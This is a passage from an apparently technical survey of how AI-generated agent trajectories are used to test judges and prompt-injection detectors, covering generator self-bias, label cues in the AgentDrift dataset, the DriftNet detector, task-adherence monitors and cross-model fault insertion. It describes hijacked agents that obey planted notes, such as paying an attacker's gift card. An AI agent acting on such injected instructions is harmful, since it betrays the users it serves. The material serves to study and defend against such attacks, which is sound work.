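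An advantage can also arise when the generator supplies no answers. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts for translation, 200 for each pair of languages. All three models then translated every text, and a quality metric unrelated to any of the three ranked the translations from 1 to 3.

When translating into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on those of the other two. When the generator also judged the translations, the gap grew to 0.26 to 0.55 places, and every model ranked itself first. This larger gap combines the generator advantage with self-preference. Xu and colleagues' significance test for this comparison shows that the combined effect is larger than the effect of the texts alone, but not that the effect of the texts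 alone differs from zero.

The bias arose partly because the models wrote poorly in these languages. About 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT-4.1's got stuck repeating phrases, and a model translated its own broken text better than the others did. Asking for a reference translation along with the text increased the bias, since the model could then avoid anything it couldn't translate. For all three models, the combined bias was lower on the most varied texts than on the most repetitive ones, but only slightly for GPT-4.1.

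When the models wrote in English for translation into other languages, the texts alone gave them no consistent advantage. Gemini and GPT-4.1 ranked slightly lower on their own texts (by 0.02 and 0.05 places), and Claude ranked slightly higher (by 0.08). Most agent trajectories are in English, so the repetition that Xu and colleagues observed in Bemba and Aymara is unlikely to matter much for them. But Xu and colleagues also found a self-bias in open-ended chat when the same model wrote the prompts and judged the answers.

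### Swapping the generator in RankJudge

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest equivalent to an agent dataset with planted faults. It uses pairs of chats in which an assistant answers questions about a machine-learning paper, a biomedical text or a company's annual report. One chat in each pair has a single planted flaw, such as an invented answer or a contradiction of an earlier turn. A judge gets credit only if it picks the better chat and names both the flawed turn and the type of flaw.

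GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the chats, and ranked second among 21 judges, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tang and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.7 write a second set from the same pool of documents, with the same prompts and checks, and ran all 21 judges again. GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh, Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to third, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written neither set, stayed first.

The other judges' ranks barely moved. The rank correlation between the two sets was 0.917 across all 21 judges and 0.979 without the two generators. With 19 judges, a correlation that high means that none moved more than four places relative to the rest, so close relatives of the generators, such as GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, cannot have gained or lost much. A difference in difficulty cannot explain the pattern, because a harder set lowers every judge's score and leaves the ranks unchanged.

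Tang and colleagues call this self-preference, but favoring its own writing would not help a judge, because a single model wrote both chats in each pair. More likely, a model interprets words like "evasive" or "disorganized" the same way when it writes an answer and when it judges one. Some labels are open to interpretation, and on those pairs a judge that shares the generator's interpretation is marked correct. When the researchers checked 120 pairs by hand, they removed 17 because the label was wrong or ambiguous. They also dropped the hardest 5% of all pairs, where such labels were most common, but nobody checked the rest by hand.

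The size of the effect is uncertain. The first set has 652 pairs, while the second has only 107, which were not checked by humans or filtered to remove the hardest pairs. In the original ranking, places 3 to 9 are only 93 rating points apart, and each rating has a margin of error of about 50 points, so a shift of a few places means little. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the two models that changed roles both moved a long way in the expected direction.

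### Two studies that reported no bias

Shin, Song and colleagues (2025) made a similar swap in *ROLECONFLICTBENCH* and concluded that their generator had no advantage. Their benchmark consists of short stories in which two of the narrator's roles make competing demands, such as a scientist's experiment and a family pilgrimage. The evaluated model chooses which role should come first, and its score measures how far its choices depart from the more urgent demand, so lower scores are better.

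GPT-4.1 wrote the original stories, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a second version.

| Evaluated model | Stories by GPT-4.1 | Stories by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Improvement on Gemini's stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.1 | 66.3 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.3 | 73.5 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 76.5 | 75.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.4 | 79.3 | 1.1 |

As Shin and colleagues argue, Gemini 2.5 Flash does best on both sets and the order of the four models stays the same, but this does not rule out an advantage for models on their own stories. The two small models wrote neither set, so their scores can be used to compare the sets' difficulty. They score about 1.1 points better on Gemini's stories, which are therefore slightly easier. After correcting for this, the advantage on their own stories is 1.3 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The latter is not negligible,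 since the ten models in the main experiment span less than 14 points, but it comes from a single swap with only two reference models, both smaller models from the same families as the generators.

Wrong labels probably contribute little here. Three authors reviewed the situations behind the original stories. In a sample of 300, the majority vote of three outside annotators matched the urgency labels 98% of the time.

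*Counsel* is the only one of these studies that uses agent runs. The agents, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3, handled customer requests or analysed data. The judges were GPT-OSS-120B, at low and high reasoning effort, and the same Qwen3 model. Human annotators checked every error that a judge flagged. No judge flagged its own family's steps significantly less often than the other family's.

That tests leniency, but a generator advantage would have to appear in how often the judges were right. The published counts allow a partial check of this for the customer-support runs. The table gives the share of flags where the annotators agreed that the step contained an error.

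| Judge | Runs by GPT-OSS-20B | Runs by Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 89% of 218 flags | 76% of 157 flags |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 59% of 219 flags | 56% of 206 flags |
| Qwen3 | 90% of 117 flags | 89% of 87 flags |

With two families, the counts give only the sum of their advantages, which is about 12 points with GPT-OSS-120B at high effort and 2 points at low effort. The margins of error would be roughly 12 and 13 points if every flag were independent, but they are wider because many flags come from the same run. Both figures are compatible with no advantage and with one large enough to reorder a leaderboard. They also leave out errors that the judges missed, because the annotators reviewed only what the judges had flagged.

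### Why the results differ

| Study | Material | Source of the correct answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Exam questions | The generator | Scores about 10% (maths) and 6% (language) too high relative to other models |
| Xu and colleagues | Texts to translate | None; an independent metric ranks the translations | 0.09 to 0.24 rank places into English, no consistent effect out of English |
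| Tang and colleagues | Chats with a planted flaw | The generation prompt, with checks by a model | Generators gain several ranks, others barely move |
| Shin and colleagues | Short stories | Assigned urgency levels, checked by people | Same order of models; 1.3 and 4.7 points after correction |
| *Counsel* | Real agent runs | Human annotators | No significant leniency; too few data to exclude an advantage in accuracy |

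The source of the answers probably explains much of the apparent conflict between these results. The advantage is clearest where the generator's own judgement helps determine the answer key, as in the exam questions and, less directly, in RankJudge's flaw types. The type of task may also matter, since RankJudge requires three correct answers at once, including a category that the generator had to interpret, while the role-conflict stories require a choice between two options. Part of the apparent conflict is also statistical, because an unchanged ranking of four models and a non-significant test on a few hundred flags are both weak evidence that there is no advantage.

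For agent trajectories, this suggests that the advantage depends on the kind of fault. A judge can check the trajectory to see whether an agent called check_eligibility before paying, so it gains little by thinking like the generator. But judges can disagree about whether a reply was evasive or a route to the refund was inefficient, and a judge that shares the generator's standards could score several points higher on such faults.

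None of these studies directly tests whether models score better on data they generated. A direct test would need at least two generators, with every evaluator judging the data from each. Reliably detecting a 5-point advantage for a judge with about 80% accuracy would take roughly 1,000 trajectories per generator, even before allowing for uncertainty in the reference scores. AgentDrift is large enough, but it has only one generator, so there is no second set of data on which to compare that model's score.

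## Features that give the label away

A generator's habits can reveal the labels to every evaluator, as well as giving some evaluators an advantage. Pinjari and Saint-Germain measured this leakage on AgentDrift by testing how well simple rules predict the labels without using the agent's actions.

### When a writing habit becomes a cue

Whether a phrase such as "I can proceed directly" is a label cue depends on how often it appears in each class. If a model writes it in 40% of its refund runs, faulty and clean alike, a detector gains nothing by looking for it. If the phrase turns up in 40% of the faulty runs but only 5% of the clean ones, it has become a cue. With equal numbers of faulty and clean runs, the best rule that uses a single yes-or-no feature has an accuracy of

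$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_{\text{faulty}} - p_{\text{clean}} \rvert,$$

where the two $p$'s are the shares of runs that contain the feature. Here that is 67.5%, and several weak cues together can do much better.

A missing call to check_eligibility also predicts the label, but the missing call is the fault itself and would be a fault in a run from any source. The phrase predicts the label only because of how this dataset was made.

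Features that give the label away arise most easily when different authors wrote the two classes. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) examined tests in which a model has to tell true answers from false ones. They gave a simple classifier six features of each answer, such as length and number of negations, but not the question. On MedHallu, which pairs conclusions from medical papers with wrong answers written by a language model, the classifier reached a rank accuracy of 0.821. On HaluEval QA it reached 0.973, mainly because the wrong answers average 11.2 words and the right ones 2.3.

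Using one generator for both classes removes this difference in authorship. But the generator still receives different instructions for faulty and clean runs, which can lead it to write the two classes differently.

### How AgentDrift's labels work

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote all 12,536 AgentDrift trajectories, which cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. Each prompt contained a task, a "world" (an invented user with a company and contacts), and instructions for one kind of run with a single worked example. The model wrote the whole run and its step labels in one go.

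A step can be ordinary, carry an injected instruction that the agent goes on to obey, carry one that the agent refuses, or serve the attacker (a hijacked step). Pinjari and Saint-Germain use the term "label grammar" for the rules that fix the order in which these labels may appear. Runs fall into four categories, and the attacked category has three patterns. The last column below applies them to the kettle refund, where a note planted in the order record demands payment to a gift card.

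| Kind of run | Runs | Order of steps | Kettle version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4,000 | Ordinary throughout | No note; the customer gets the refund |
| Attacked: full hijack | 3,136 | Ordinary, injection, then only hijacked steps | The agent pays the gift card and serves the attacker to the end |
| Attacked: partial hijack | 1,500 | Ordinary, injection, one or two hijacked steps, ordinary | The agent pays the gift card, notices the mistake and returns to the refund |
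| Attacked: delayed execution | 900 | Ordinary, injection, ordinary, one hijacked step, ordinary | The agent reads the note, checks eligibility, pays the gift card and replies as usual |
| Resisted attack | 1,500 | Ordinary, refused injection, ordinary | The agent rejects the note and refunds the customer |
| Harmless look-alike | 1,500 | Ordinary throughout | The record asks staff to copy in the shop's own audit address, and the agent does |

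Detectors that flag any injected text will wrongly flag resisted attacks, and those that flag any alarming words will wrongly flag look-alikes. Keyword search does poorly on this data because at least one of 26 suspicious terms appears in 71.0% of attacked runs, but also in 94.7% of resisted attacks and 97.3% of look-alikes.

### What the generator repeated

Almost all the injected texts (99.7%) are unique, but many are similar. An address at the same invented domain, ext-audit.com, appears in 28.9% of them. Among the look-alikes, 75.3% mention $5,000 and 75.9% mention an audit address at the user's own company. Pinjari and Saint-Germain attribute this repetition to the single worked example in each set of instructions and to the model's tendency to reuse a pattern. A detector trained on this data could learn to treat ext-audit.com as a sign of an attack and $5,000 as a sign of a harmless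 look-alike. They recommend masking such addresses and amounts at test time.

The attacks also turned out more alike than planned. The prompts asked for six families of attack, including data theft, direct damage and false premises that distort the agent's reasoning. Sending something to an outside address is typical of data theft and should be rare in most of the others, but it occurs in 57% of data-theft runs and 47% to 54% of runs in each of the other five families.

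This habit was strong even in banking, where the agents have no tool for sending messages. The model wrote 2,416 full hijacks for banking, and the program that checks the format rejected 2,160 of them. In about nine out of ten rejected runs, the agent had tried to send or forward an email. The family names are therefore unreliable as labels, and a detector that learns one kind of attack will do well on runs that are supposed to represent six kinds.

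Some cues come from the instructions. In a full hijack, the agent's thoughts must show that it believes the injected text. In a resisted attack, the agent must explain its refusal in two or three sentences. These explanations average 54 words, while thoughts in the whole corpus average 79 characters, or roughly 13 words. A rule that looks only for a very long thought would probably find many resisted attacks. Real agents may ignore an injection without commenting on it.

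The position of the injection also helps predict the label. It nearly always comes at the third step in full hijacks and at the second step in other attacks, including resisted ones. By the published counts, 2,983 runs have an injection at step 3 or 4, and the attack succeeds in all but seven of them. A detector that recognises injected text at either step can therefore predict, without using the rest of the run, that the agent will obey.

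### Names that predict the category

The strongest cue that Pinjari and Saint-Germain measured came from a scheduling accident. They meant to create 50 worlds per domain and use them for every kind of run, but each domain's six jobs (one per kind of run) started at the same time. In four domains, jobs that found no saved worlds created their own, so most worlds in those domains belong to only one kind of run. In the email domain, the worlds had been saved before the jobs started, so all six jobs shared one set.

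A lookup that uses no model measured the effect. For each test run, it finds the training runs with the identical world and predicts their most common category, or predicts an ordinary run if no training run has that world. The lookup separated attacked runs from all others with 86.1% accuracy, compared with 55.8% for always choosing the larger class. Its accuracy was between 93.3% and 98.2% in the four affected domains and 47.7% in email.

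This would have happened even if the generator had written better trajectories. The names are harmless in themselves, and someone reading the trajectories one by one would be unlikely to notice that one invented bank customer appears only in hijacked runs.

### What the surface baseline rules out

Pinjari and Saint-Germain also trained a deliberately crude detector to check whether shortcuts could solve the benchmark. It is a logistic regression on six features: the number of steps, the number of outside recipients, whether there are any outside recipients, whether there are any outside links, the number of calls to tools that send or delete things, and the number of suspicious keywords.

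These six features are not enough to solve AgentDrift. This baseline found 55.4% of the attacks in the test set. It found 88.0% of the full hijacks but only 8.2% of the partial hijacks and 23.1% of the delayed executions. It also flagged 10.5% of ordinary runs, 11.6% of look-alikes and 18.7% of resisted attacks.

The baseline's weak result does not justify the paper's broader conclusion that keyword and pattern-matching shortcuts cannot succeed on the benchmark. The paper's counts imply that the baseline is 73.3% accurate overall, almost 13 points below the name lookup on the same test runs. The baseline also leaves out the ext-audit.com address, the $5,000 motif, the length of the thoughts and the position of the injection. Its low accuracy shows only that the features it does use give little away.

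The low score on partial hijacks also doesn't prove that a detector has to follow the sequence of events. The paper attributes the score to one or two bad steps being averaged away among the good ones. But the baseline's most heavily weighted feature is whether any step has an outside recipient, so a single hijacked step can trigger it. The baseline flagged partial hijacks less often than ordinary runs, which suggests that the generator seldom gave them an outside recipient. They may be hard for this baseline simply because it lacks a feature that would detect them.

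### The reviewer that rejected the look-alikes

Before the manual audit, Pinjari and Saint-Germain had the generator itself review every trajectory at a low temperature, with a checklist for each category.

| Kind of run | Share the reviewing model approved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.6% |
| Full hijack | 3.6% |
| Partial hijack | 45.2% |
| Delayed execution | 1.4% |
| Resisted attack | 38.3% |
| Harmless look-alike | 0.4% |

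The model rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 look-alikes, often on the grounds that they contained suspicious content and needed a malicious label. The look-alikes were legitimate requests to colleagues or to the user's own company. The model most often faulted the attacked runs for having labels in the wrong order, but a program confirmed that the order was correct in every run. It also flagged some attacks as too obvious, which is a matter of quality and doesn't affect the labels.

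People then read 200 trajectories of each kind and found that every step label was right in 99.6% of them. The reviewing model had mostly responded to how alarming a trajectory looked.

If the team had used these verdicts as a filter, it would have kept six look-alikes and made the dataset much easier to game. About 55% of the runs without a successful attack now contain a suspicious keyword. Filtering would lower this to about 34%, assuming that the approved runs of each kind are typical, while the figure for attacked runs would stay at 71%. Validation by a language model can therefore create a label cue, here by removing the examples that make keywords a poor guide to the label.

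### DriftNet and the limits of a single generator

A follow-up, *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), trained a small detector on the same corpus. A ready-made text encoder turns each step into a list of numbers. Four more numbers encode whether the step's action involves email addresses or links outside the user's known contacts. A transformer with about 1.8 million parameters then reads the whole sequence and labels both the run and every step.

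In a new split of the data, no task appears in both the training and the test set. On 1,722 test runs, DriftNet found 98.5% of the attacks, including 98.6% of the partial hijacks and 93.2% of the delayed executions. It flagged none of the 218 resisted attacks and 6 of the 204 look-alikes. The surface baseline, retrained on the same split, found 57.9% of the attacks and 11.1% of the partial hijacks. DriftNet missed 12 attacks. In nine of them, the supposed injection contains no recognisable instruction, so those nine misses probably reflect errors in the dataset.

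The new split separates tasks but not worlds, and the name lookup still scored 86.9% on it. DriftNet's encoder reads the names, so Pinjari and Saint-Germain accept that names could explain part of its success at classifying whole runs. They argue that names cannot explain how it found the exact injection step in 98.7% of attacked runs. This argument is weaker than it looks because, in four domains, the names often reveal the pattern of attack, and the pattern almost determines the step. The pattern alone is enough to identify the right step in 94.8% of the attacks in the corpus.

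The email runs are better evidence that DriftNet does not depend on names, because the names there do not reveal the category. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct, is 0.990 for email and 0.983 overall, so the names are unlikely to explain most of the result. But the fixed positions and scripted thoughts occur in email as well as in the other four domains, so this comparison cannot show how much they contribute.

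Pinjari and Saint-Germain limit their results to this one generator. DriftNet may have learned how Llama-3.3-70B portrays a deceived agent, and splitting the data by task would not reveal this because the same model wrote the runs on both sides of the split. Another generator might invent different addresses, place the injection later or give the agent terser thoughts. The section "How results carry over to real agent runs" covers whether such a detector works outside generated data.

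### Rules that ignore the behaviour

The easiest check is a content-blind baseline, a classifier or fixed rule that uses only features that should not determine the label. A builder can try the number of steps, the length of the longest thought, the position of a particular tool call and the properties of the stored file. Checking names and other identifiers requires a lookup like the one for AgentDrift's worlds.

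Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, found that in one safety benchmark for models that interpret images, the photographs of unsafe scenes tend to be larger than those of safe scenes. The rule "unsafe if the longest side exceeds 640 pixels" gets 82.3% of the cases right, which matches or beats six of seven commercial models.

Those models may not have used image size. On a corrected subset where the image-size rule performs at chance, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 81.8%, the same as before, and Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 88.4% to 92.0%. A model that has never seen the benchmark's labels has no basis for associating large images with danger. Label cues are therefore the biggest problem for detectors, such as DriftNet, that were trained or tuned on similar data. A cue that matches an untrained judge's expectations can still mislead it, as alarming words misled the reviewer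 of AgentDrift.

A detector that has learned such cues may also do badly on other kinds of data. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests prompt-injection detectors on prompts in unfamiliar formats, such as text wrapped to look like tool output. It reports that the main effect is more false alarms on harmless prompts, because the detectors had learned to associate certain surface forms with attacks.

For methods that locate a fault, the equivalent baseline is to choose the same position every time. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always choosing the last step is right for 88% of the failures in one set of airline runs and 96% in one set of retail runs. A method with 85% accuracy on either set would do worse than this rule, even though its accuracy looks high.

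Training on shuffled labels, a common check, does not detect cues that give the label away. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), a prompt-injection detector trained on random labels scored 0.492 on correctly labelled test data, which is about chance. This shows that the original score of 0.998 did not come from memorised noise. But a detector that relies on a cue would pass the same check, because shuffling the training labels breaks the link between the cue and the label.

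When a baseline finds a cue, the builder can remove the examples that contribute most to it. Namjoo and colleagues did this with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and reduced the rank accuracy of their six features from 0.715 to 0.528. Only 476 of the 790 question pairs remained, and the procedure balances only the features that the builder measures.

### Splits by task, world and generator

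After a split, a detector can still exploit anything that the training and test data share. DriftNet's task split stops a detector from recognising tasks, but the name lookup worked as well as before. Pinjari and Saint-Germain suggest assigning each world, with its names, entirely to the training or the test data. Alternatively, a builder can replace names with placeholders such as "a contact" or "an outside address", which keep the information a detector legitimately needs.

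A generator-held-out split does the same for writing style. The detector trains on runs by models A and B, and its test runs come from model C. Every generator has to supply both clean and faulty runs, or its style becomes a cue to the label. A similar problem occurs in collections of malicious prompts. The benchmark in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) combines 17 datasets, of which six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A classifier can get most of those 11 right by recognising which dataset a prompt comes from. The paper therefore also tests classifiers on datasets held out of training. According to research cited in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), ordinary splits overstate rank accuracy by several points compared with testing on held-out datasets.

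When a detector is trained on runs by models A and B and tested on runs by a held-out model C, the test can still contain the same cues. If C receives the same worked examples as A and B, it may copy the same $5,000 transfer, and the detector can still use it to guess the label. A lower score on C's runs may mean that the detector relied on features specific to A and B, or just that C's runs are harder. To find out which, a builder can train a second detector on other runs by C and compare the two detectors on the same test runs.

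### Matched pairs with a shared opening

A matched pair consists of a faulty and a clean trajectory for the same task, as alike as possible except for the fault. In StepShield, the model writes both trajectories from scratch, so their openings can differ even before the fault. Using the same opening word for word in both prevents this.

He, Wang and Zhang (2026) built such pairs in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* to test monitors that check whether an agent is still doing its assigned task. Claude Opus 4.6 acted as the agent in all 248 runs. Of these, 81 are byte-for-byte identical to a clean run of the same task up to the step where the fault begins. At that step the agent receives an extra instruction, for example to take on a role that nobody authorised. They checked every run by hand and regenerated about 15%.

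Both runs share the same opening, so nothing in it can reveal which one is faulty. The text after that point can, because the agent writes it under an additional instruction. Length can also give the label away. He and colleagues deliberately let the length of the runs vary, but this helps only if the lengths of clean and faulty runs vary in the same way. Another 87 of their runs are faulty in less obvious ways, and some of these continue after the task is complete, which tends to make them longer.

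He and colleagues also ran a check that would suit many other datasets. They kept a trajectory fixed and replaced its task, so that the agent's actions no longer fitted the request. A detector that relies only on features of the run would give the same score both times. Their monitor separated the swapped cases from the originals with a rank accuracy between 0.962 and 0.999, depending on the domain. It therefore takes the task into account, but a mismatch such as a kettle refund in response to a request for a financial analysis is much easier to detect than a skipped eligibility check.

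*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard model on runs that share an opening. Its pipeline first writes a run with one planned unsafe action, then keeps everything before that action and writes two safe continuations. In one, the agent refuses, and in the other, it recognises the risk and finishes the task safely. The pipeline also writes a separate harmless run with the same tools, so that a call to a tool such as `issue_refund` does not become a sign of danger in itself.

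Adding these harmless runs while holding the number of training examples constant raised the F1 score on one outside benchmark from 69.2 to 75.2. Zheng and colleagues do not report a comparison that isolates the effect of the shared openings, so the argument for them is based mainly on logic.

Both runs of a matched pair should go on the same side of the data split. Otherwise, a detector may recognise the opening of a clean run from training and treat any departure from it as a fault. If one model wrote the opening and another inserts the fault, the author changes at the same point as the label ("Using different models to write the trajectory and insert the fault").

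## Using different models to write the trajectory and insert the fault

In cross-model pairing, one model writes the trajectory, a different model inserts the fault, and the combination varies across the dataset. The variation matters because if model A wrote every trajectory and model B inserted every fault, B's wording would occur in all the faulty runs and none of the clean ones.

### The grid of generators and injectors

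Four models give 16 ordered pairs of generator and injector, since model A writing the trajectory and model B inserting the fault is a different pair from the reverse. In 4 of the 16, one model does both jobs, which leaves 12 pairs of different models. If model A is also one of the evaluators under test, 6 of these 12 do not involve it.

| | Injector A | Injector B | Injector C | Injector D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
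| **Generator A** | Same model | Involves A | Involves A | Involves A |
| **Generator B** | Involves A | Same model | Free of A | Free of A |
| **Generator C** | Involves A | Free of A | Same model | Free of A |
| **Generator D** | Involves A | Free of A | Free of A | Same model |

A pool of $k$ models has $k(k-1)$ ordered pairs of different models, and $(k-1)(k-2)$ of them leave out any given member. A pool of two has no such pairs, so a builder who wants to test a member of the pool needs at least three models.

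Suppose A scores 6 points too high on runs it wrote and 4 points too high on faults it inserted, and that the two effects add up. On a dataset that A made alone, its score is 10 points too high. Across the 12 pairs, A is the generator in three and the injector in another three, so the average excess is $(3 \times 6 + 3 \times 4)/12 = 2.5$ points. On the 6 pairs without A, the excess is zero.

Scoring each model only on pairs that exclude it gives A and B different tests. They share only two of their six pairs, the ones where C writes and D inserts or D writes and C inserts. If all four models are under test, no pair excludes all of them. Evaluators from outside the pool, preferably not closely related to any model in it, avoid this problem and can use all 12 pairs.

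### What the grid can separate

Let $y_m(g,j)$ be the accuracy of evaluator $m$ on trajectories that $g$ wrote and in which $j$ inserted the fault. A simple additive model splits it into five parts:

$$y_m(g,j) = \mu_m + G_m(g) + I_m(j) + X_m(g,j) + D_m\,\mathbf{1}[g=j].$$

The last symbol is 1 when the same model does both jobs and 0 otherwise. By convention, the generator effects $G$ and the injector effects $I$ each sum to zero over the pool. The interactions $X$ sum to zero along every row, every column and the diagonal.

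| Term | Meaning | What an evenly filled grid does with it |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu_m$ | Average score on the pairs of different models | Gives the score to report |
| $G_m(g)$ | How much easier or harder $m$ finds runs by $g$ | Balances it and makes it measurable |
| $I_m(j)$ | How much easier or harder $m$ finds faults by $j$ | Balances it and makes it measurable |
| $X_m(g,j)$ | Peculiarities of one particular combination | Only averages it |
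| $D_m$ | The extra effect of one model in both roles | Keeps it out of the 12 pairs; measuring it requires the other 4 |

When a single model writes the whole dataset, all five parts are combined in one number, so if a judge scores badly, nobody can tell whether the runs are confusing or the faults are subtle. The grid pairs every generator with several injectors and every injector with several generators, so the two effects can be estimated separately. Comparing $G_A(A)$ with the same term for reference evaluators gives A's advantage as generator, and the same comparison for $I$ gives its advantage as injector.

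Averaging is weaker than balancing. If one of the 12 pairs happens to produce runs that are 24 points easier, the evaluator's average still rises by 2 points. A habit that all four models share is worse, because it adds its full effect to $\mu_m$ and looks like skill or the lack of it.

Leaving out the four same-model pairs also makes the analysis slightly harder. Generator A's row then has no faults inserted by A, so its simple average is off by a third of A's injector effect. A regression that fits all the terms together corrects this. The additive form fails near 0% or 100% because scores can't go past those limits, so a builder should fit log-odds instead of percentages in those ranges.

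### The case for pairing

Pairing is useful only if models leave recognisable traces in agent runs, and there is good evidence that they do. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) identified which of 24 models was driving a coding agent with 91% to 99% accuracy, depending on the software that connected the model to its tools. They used six complete runs for each identification, on tasks that bring out differences such as whether the agent checks its edits and how it recovers from a temporary failure. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports 98% accuracy for conversations, and 95% for telling GPT-OSS-20B from the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

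A model's actions can identify it as well as its wording. Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, had six models copy awkward strings into tool calls, and told five of them to pretend to be GPT-4o. A classifier based on wording named the right model only 29.6% of the time, against about 17% for guessing. A classifier based on the errors in the tool calls and the order of the attempted repairs reached 96.0% with 50 strings, and 65.2% with one. In *Known By Their Actions* (2026), which covers web-browsing agents, timing was the most revealing feature. Stored trajectories often lack timing, but when the researchers trained their classifier on runs with added delays, it relied instead on features such as where the agent clicked.

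The traces must also affect scores. They did in the exam questions and chats described above ("Do models score better on test data they made?"), where models scored higher on material they had made. Pairing may be much less useful for evaluators unrelated to the generator. *EpiQAL* (2026), a test of epidemiological reasoning, used a second generator to remake a sample of its questions. With models related to the generators excluded, the rank correlations between the two versions were 0.92, 0.76 and 1.00 for the test's three parts. Two of the parts became somewhat harder, so the generator affected the models' scores more than their ranking.

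The third claim is that using one model for both roles does more harm than using a different model for each. This claim distinguishes pairing from simply using several models, but there is no direct evidence for it. It is plausible, because a generator that miscounts the refund window will not detect the mistake when it later inserts a fault into the same run, whereas another model might.

Finally, the models in the pool must differ from each other. In *AgentTrace*, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B could not be told apart by their first error in a tool call, only by the repairs that followed. Two models from one family therefore make a weaker pair than two from different companies.

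### A change of author at the faulty step

The main objection to pairing is that it can create its own label cue. If A writes the kettle run and B rewrites step 4, the run switches authors at the faulty step. A's thoughts might be as short as "Order found. Policy next.", while B's step 4 reads "Since the kettle arrived only 12 days ago, I can go ahead and process this refund for the customer." A detector could flag the run for the change of tone without ever looking for the eligibility check.

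If every faulty run has two authors and every clean run has one, a detector can score well by detecting only the change of author, not the fault. If it fires on 90% of runs with two authors and on 10% of runs with one, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faulty and on clean runs) is 90%.

Nobody seems to have tested this argument on agent trajectories. The closest evidence comes from fiction. *CollabStory* (Venkatraman, Tripto and Lee, 2024) had up to five small open models take turns writing a story, and varied the order so that no model always wrote the beginning or the end. Classifiers trained on these stories predicted whether two consecutive sentences came from the same model with an F1 score above 0.8. Naming the model that wrote a passage was harder, with scores between 0.6 and 0.75, but a fault detector would only need to identify the change of model.

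Handovers were probably easier to detect in these stories than they would be in an agent run. Each model saw only a short summary of the story so far and its last sentence, so the plot may have jumped at the handover, whereas an injector usually sees the whole run. The experiment also compared handovers with sentences from the middle of a passage and never had a model take over from itself, so the classifiers may have partly detected the restart rather than the new author.

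Methods for locating such changes are also improving. *Segmenting Human-LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a statistical technique for finding shifts in a time series to mark where the author of a text switches between a person and a model.

Detectors trained on such data are the most exposed to this cue, as they are to other label cues. The effect on untrained judges is less clear. *Better Call Claude* (2025) found that language models without special training are sensitive to changes of author between sentences in Reddit discussions, but its prompt asks them to look for changes and tells them that there is at least one. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) cites two studies in which reasoning models detected tampering with their own reasoning only at modest rates, even when asked. A judge looking for misconduct may not notice a change of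 style. If it does, it could suspect the odd step for its style alone and would always be correct, because that step is the one with the inserted fault.

### Sham edits

The remedy is to give clean runs a second author too, using a sham edit in which the injector rewrites part of the trajectory without adding a fault. In the kettle example, B would keep the call to check_eligibility and reword only the thought before the payment. The author-change detector now fires on 90% of faulty runs and 90% of clean ones, so its balanced accuracy falls to 50%.

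Partial coverage gives partial protection. If a share $q$ of the clean runs has a sham edit, the detector's balanced accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[0.9 + 1 - (0.9q + 0.1(1-q))\big] = 0.9 - 0.4q,$$

so sham edits in half the clean runs still leave it at 70%.

Sham edits must also resemble the real ones. A model may write a longer thought when justifying a skipped check than when only rephrasing an existing thought. If sham edits trigger the detector 70% of the time instead of 90%, its accuracy is 60%. Builders should therefore match the position and length of the edits, then test whether a content-blind baseline can tell faulty runs from sham-edited ones. A validator also has to confirm that the rewording did not accidentally introduce a fault.

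When the injector writes everything after the fault, the agent's habits may change for the rest of the run, because models differ in how they act as well as in how they write. Rewording one thought in the clean counterpart is not an adequate control for this. The same injector also needs to continue the clean counterpart from the same step, without inserting a fault.

Sham edits in clean runs don't help when a test asks where the fault is, because a faulty run still contains only one rewritten step, and a method can locate the fault by finding that step. To prevent this, the injector also has to reword other steps of the faulty run. With two sham edits beside the real one, a method that picks a rewritten step at random is right one time in three.

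Existing datasets come close to this design. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) has 637 pairs of runs, 49 for each of 13 kinds of fault. Each pair consists of a run with an injected fault and a matching control. For some kinds of fault, pattern checks make sure that the control does not already contain similar behaviour, such as a message to an outside address. These checks make the clean label more trustworthy, but a control balances authorship only if the injector has rewritten the control too.

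Sham edits also improve the scoring. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the rate at which a judge flags the clean originals from the rate at which it flags the faulty versions. A judge given only the request and the reply flagged 84% of the faults that broke the outcome, but subtracting its rate on the clean originals left only 39 points. For faults that left the outcome intact, the subtraction reduced its rate from 45% to 5 points.

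A sham-edited version, rewritten without adding a fault, separates the effect of the rewriting from the effect of the fault. Suppose a judge flags 85% of faulty runs, 25% of sham-edited runs and 10% of untouched runs. The rewriting then accounts for 15 of the 75 percentage points between faulty and untouched runs, and the fault accounts for the other 60.

### One author for the run and the error

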